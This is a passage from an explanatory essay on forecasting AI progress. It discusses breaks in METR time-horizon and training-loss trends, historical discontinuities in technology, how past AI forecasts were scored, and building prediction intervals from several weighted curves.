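In a research note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed a possible explanation, which METR presents as a hypothesis that has had less review than its usual reports. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as the intermediate steps of a reasoning model, and a model that gets better at this can score higher on benchmarks with almost the same base model. ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect both base-model improvements and better use of tokens, while loss reflects only the former. Techkoll reports that the balance between the two has changed over time at OpenAI.

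The idea explains the earlier mismatch well. o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with the same loss, and the main difference between them was that o1 wrote out long reasoning. The 2026 mismatch is harder to explain, because gains from using output tokens would have to slow down around when gains from pretraining sped up, and by enough to keep the total on its old trend. That could be a coincidence, or OpenAI may have moved researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning back to pretraining. The loss on OpenAI's code may also have improved more than the models' general ability.

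METR or OpenAI could test the hypothesis by giving every model the same low limit on output tokens and recalculating the capability scores. Better use of long reasoning would then add little to the scores, so the early 2026 break should appear in them if the hypothesis is right. If the scores still rose in a straight line, the loss record probably overstates how much OpenAI's base models improved.

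## How often trends break, and how wide an interval should be

World population, ECI scores and OpenAI's training loss all departed from their old trends, but people write about such trends partly because they broke. A forecaster needs cases collected more systematically to judge how likely the next break is.

### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. According to the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, it found candidates by asking for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google for images of abrupt graphs. This produced about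 ninety suggestions, and the researchers pursued those that looked promising and had usable data.

The size of each jump is the number of years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, 39 of which were equal to at least a hundred years. Many were in records so sparse or noisy that a large departure from the trend was not very surprising. The paper counts only ten events that clearly broke an established trend by a century or more, including the development of the first nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as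 powerful. Nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

Clear jumps of that size occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%). Because the researchers went looking for jumps, AI Impacts treats its figures as no more than a loose upper bound for technology in general. The average rate was only about 0.1% per trend per year.

That low rate is less reassuring for AI than it looks, because AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress and AI progresses very fast. At METR's latest pace, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by about ten billion. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend, which matters a great deal to AI forecasters but is far too small a jump for AI Impacts to count.

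The number of jumps also depends on which curve is fitted to the past data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the size of British warships had been growing more like a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that hyperbola, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early, and the warships had no jumps. Ships did not keep following that curve, and Grace's impression is that nobody built one larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

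Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, about as many as the 16 with clear jumps of ten years or more. In 14 of the 15, a change coincided with a jump. If that pattern is real, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards. Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking, and the method probably explains part of it. AI Impacts usually waited for two surprising points in a row before it recognized a faster trend, so the start of a faster trend could easily be counted as a jump from the old one.

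The two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jumps of ten or more years' progress. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied 1,552 record scores on 435 machine-learning benchmarks up to November 2021. They fitted a model of how improvements shrink as a benchmark ages, and about 2% of its predictions were off by a factor of more than seven. They concluded that an improvement ten times the size of recent ones should happen at most about one time in fifty.

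They could not do the same for lasting changes of pace, because they had too little data to test any model of when breaks happen. They had also collected 25 long series of records for finishing video games quickly, but only a few showed a break in trend, and none clearly showed two.

### How long a trend should last

Because so few breaks have been recorded, one alternative is to use the trend's age. In the Astral Codex Ten post about sigmoids, Alexander proposes that a trend nobody understands should last about as long again as it already has, a rule known as Lindy's Law. In his example, a visitor to a geyser reads on a sign when it last erupted. If that was ten minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour is quite likely. If it was 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have to have arrived just before the end of a very long gap.

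The arithmetic needs only one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. Let T be the trend's age and u the fraction of its life that has passed, with every value of u between 0 and 1 equally likely. The total life is T/u. The trend ends within the next s years if T/u is less than T + s, which means that u is greater than T/(T + s). So:

chance of ending within s years = 1 − T/(T + s)

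Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. Under this formula, the median remaining life is seven years, but the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long.

The answer depends heavily on which trend the forecaster has in mind.

| Trend | Age | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
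| Rapid AI progress since 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth in time horizons since early 2024 | nearly 3 years | about 40% |
| Fast fall in OpenAI's training loss since February 2026 | 10 months | about 70% |

All three descriptions are reasonable, and the rule provides no way to choose among them. Alexander uses the rule against people who predict a plateau, but the 22% also includes the chance that progress speeds up. In early 2024, when METR's trend was about five years old, the rule gave a 17% chance of a break within a year. The trend broke that year, and growth got faster.

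World population is a harder test. In 1960 the trend behind von Foerster's formula was almost two thousand years old, so under the rule it had only a 0.4% chance of ending within eight years, but growth peaked in 1968. One famous failure can't refute a rule about averages, but it shows the danger of assuming that the present is a random moment in a trend. People tend to study a trend once it has become spectacular, which may be near its end.

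The rule also assumes that the forecaster knows nothing about what drives the trend. It gives a decent starting value for the chance of a break, as long as the forecaster also tries other start dates.

### Scored forecasts of AI

Past forecasts show how well people have allowed for such breaks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic.

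| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

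Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell inside their stated intervals, and the other two were much too low. Five forecasts are too few to judge calibration. If these were 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. Two of the three successes were provisional, because they concerned the end of 2026. The one for the 80% time horizon still looks good, since METR's November update implies roughly 8 hours and Todd's range was about 5 to 9.

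In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue or fade. Todd's forecasts missed because he often chose a value halfway between the two trends, which may be a value neither trend predicts. A forecaster who thinks either trend could hold needs an interval wide enough to include both predictions.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize standard was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to such a problem in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

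Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, most of whom expected very capable AI soon. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. Forecasts were 7 points too high on one coding test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

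Respondents did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined was $16 billion a year, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The error came partly from an outdated starting figure, but many respondents had also extrapolated past growth of two to three times a year. Epoch AI calculates that even threefold growth from the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

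Some forecasts have instead expected progress too soon. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one forecaster who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Another was willing to bet that AI would prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could by the end of that year. Both predictions failed, though OpenAI published its Millennium Prize solution less than a year after the deadline. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. Those totals are hard to use for calibration unless we know how confident the forecasters were in each prediction.

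Cotra's forecast for 2026 gave a 60% interval for METR's longest time horizon. The upper end was 40 hours, about what METR estimated in November. Recent forecasts that missed have mostly been too low, but one general speed-up could explain most of those misses. They are a good reason to raise the upper end of an interval, but not to lower the probability of a slowdown.

### Intervals that are too narrow

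Far more forecasts have been resolved outside AI. Since the 1980s, researchers have run the M competitions, in which forecasting methods predict the hidden final values of many real series, mostly from business and economics. In *Forecasting in social settings*, Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) report that, on data from two of these competitions, the 95% prediction intervals from two standard families of methods contained as few as 76.8% of outcomes and never more than 95%. If the errors followed a bell curve, the worst intervals would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to contain 95% of outcomes.

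Intervals that fit past data well can still be too narrow for later data. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* examined 1,001 series and found that about the expected share of observations fell outside the intervals on the data used for fitting. On later data, the share was much higher for most series and methods.

Makridakis and colleagues give three reasons why forecast intervals are too narrow. The intervals often leave out parameter uncertainty, and they assume bell-shaped errors when large misses are more common than a bell curve implies. The biggest reason is probably that they treat the chosen model as correct, as the Ditlevsens' interval for the Atlantic collapse did. Intervals combined from several models, with weights tuned on other series, contained 94.5% of outcomes on the same data. The University of Nicosia's *The M competitions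 and their far reaching contributions* says the two most accurate methods in the fourth competition were the first its organizers knew of to get 95% intervals right.

Forecasters of AI progress have a harder job because their records are short. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested forecasting methods on nine kinds of simulated series. Classical methods gave intervals that were too narrow on average when they had only 24 observations, and OpenAI's loss record has 13. The 80% intervals from Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 contained 80% to 83% of outcomes on average, but their coverage in individual tests ranged from 58% to 92%. No method was reliable on all nine kinds of series.

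Forecasters can also set the width directly from the size of their past errors, an approach called conformal prediction. This can also work well on average but fail in the cases that matter. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026), 95% intervals for customer orders contained 92% of outcomes when demand was smooth but only about 74% when it was irregular. Similar methods in *conformalForecast* (2026) reached about 90% coverage overall, as intended, but coverage varied noticeably over time. Past errors are a poor guide to the width needed just after a break, because most of them come from before it.

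Anyone can get high coverage by giving absurdly wide intervals. The Winkler score, which Makridakis and colleagues describe, discourages this:

score = width + (2/a) × distance by which the outcome fell outside

Here a is the chance the forecaster allowed for the outcome to fall outside the interval, such as 0.2 for an 80% interval. A lower score is better. With an 80% interval, each unit by which the outcome falls outside adds as much to the score as ten units of width.

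### Building an interval from several curves

The competition results suggest a procedure that a forecaster can follow with a short record:

1. List the curves that are plausible, including one that is slower than the recent trend and one that is faster.
2. Go back to a past date and have each curve forecast as far ahead as the new forecast will look.
3. Multiply each curve's starting weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescale the weights to add up to 100%.
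4. Reserve some probability for a break that none of the curves contains.
5. Check how often such intervals contained past outcomes, and widen them until the share is right.

For example, suppose we want an 80% interval for METR's 50% time horizon in February 2028, 15 months after METR put it at about 40 hours. Fifteen months before that estimate, in August 2025, METR measured GPT-5. Three curves from around that time were METR's seven-month doubling, gjm's exponential and Valentin2026's slowest hyperbola, with q = 5.

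Each curve also needs a margin of error. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which implies a standard deviation of about one doubling, so the example uses one doubling for all three curves. If a curve misses by d doublings, the probability of the outcome under that curve is proportional to e^(−d²/2). The three curves start with equal weights.

| Curve from August 2025 | Forecast for November 2026 | Miss in doublings | e^(−d²/2) | New weight |
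|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 10 hours | 2.0 | 0.14 | 11% |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 24 hours | 0.74 | 0.76 | 65% |
| Hyperbola, q = 5 | 120 hours | 1.58 | 0.28 | 24% |

Choosing the slowest hyperbola benefits from hindsight, because Valentin2026's first three had already reached infinity. Adding the hyperbola with q = 4 or the failed sigmoid, whose ceiling was below four hours, would change little, since each would get a weight of less than 1%. The outcome rules out that ceiling but not a higher one, so the possibility of a plateau has to be included at step 4.

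The backtest also shows the value of mixing curves. The 80% intervals from the seven-month exponential and the hyperbola would both have missed the outcome. An equal mixture of all three curves would have given 6.5 to 173 hours, which contains it. Measured in doublings, the mixture's Winkler score is 4.7, which is worse than the best single curve's 2.6 but better than the three curves' average of 6.0. Nobody knew in August 2025 which curve would be best.

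All three curves in the new forecast start at 40 hours in November 2026. The first returns to a seven-month doubling time and reaches about 180 hours by February 2028. The second continues at METR's latest pace, doubling every 3.6 months, and reaches 720 hours. The third, a hyperbola, starts at that pace, accelerates, and reaches about 3,000 hours.

Alexander's rule puts the chance of a break over 15 months at 1 − 7/8.25, or 15%. If a break happens, the example treats every average pace from a complete stall to twice the recent pace as equally likely. The last step uses invented numbers because METR's record is too short for many separate 15-month tests. Suppose seven of the forecaster's ten earlier 80% intervals contained the outcome, and the nearest miss was by half a doubling. Extending both ends of each interval by half a doubling would have brought the total to eight.

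| Method | 80% interval for February 2028 |
|---|---|
| Recent exponential alone | 300 to 1,750 hours |
| Three weighted curves | 220 to 3,600 hours |
| With a 15% chance of a break | 180 to 4,100 hours |
| Widened by half a doubling at each end | 130 to 5,800 hours |

The exponential alone gives a range from just under two working months to ten and a half, while the full procedure gives a range from about three working weeks to almost three years. The difference matters for anyone preparing for AI that can do year-long projects. The chance of a 2,000-hour horizon by February 2028 is 7% under the exponential alone and 23% under the mixture, even before the final widening.

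Looking further ahead makes the problem worse. The hyperbola in this example reaches infinity in January 2029 and still has about 20% of the total weight after the allowance for a break, so from that month on the 80% interval has no upper limit. A forecaster could get a finite limit only by finding a reason to give the hyperbola less weight.

### Guessed weights

One objection is that this procedure replaces one guess with several. The starting weights were equal only for simplicity, a single outcome determined how they changed, and the 15% came from a rule whose result depends on the start date. Readers who see only a precise-looking interval could miss all of this.

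But choosing a single curve also means choosing weights, with 100% on that curve and nothing on the rest. Explicit weights at least let other people try different ones and see how the result changes. The table shows the whole calculation repeated with one change at a time.

| Change | 80% interval for February 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 130 to 5,800 hours |
| Equal weights, ignoring the backtest | 80 to 6,600 hours |
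| Lifland's *AI 2027* weights as the starting point | 170 to 6,000 hours |
| A 30% chance of a break | 100 to 6,500 hours |
| No hyperbola | 110 to 2,800 hours |

Lifland gave steady and accelerating growth 45% each, and here the seven-month curve gets the remaining 10%. Switching to these weights, or to any of the others that keep all three curves, changes either end of the interval by less than a factor of two. Removing the hyperbola halves the upper end. So the choice of curves matters more than their exact weights, at least in this example.

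The forecasting competitions also suggest that rough weights are often good enough. Makridakis and colleagues found that, on one common measure, a plain average of two standard methods had errors only 2% to 4% larger than the tuned combination across three competitions. That result is for single-value forecasts rather than intervals. The competitions also had thousands of series on which to tune the weights, while a forecaster with one short record has much less data to support elaborate weighting.

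The objection applies more strongly to the allowance for a break, because a backtest on a record with only one or two breaks can't show whether 15% is right. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups stress-test influential AI forecasting models and systematically compare the models' predictions with what happens. Critics could start testing an interval like this one by proposing plausible curves that the forecaster left out.
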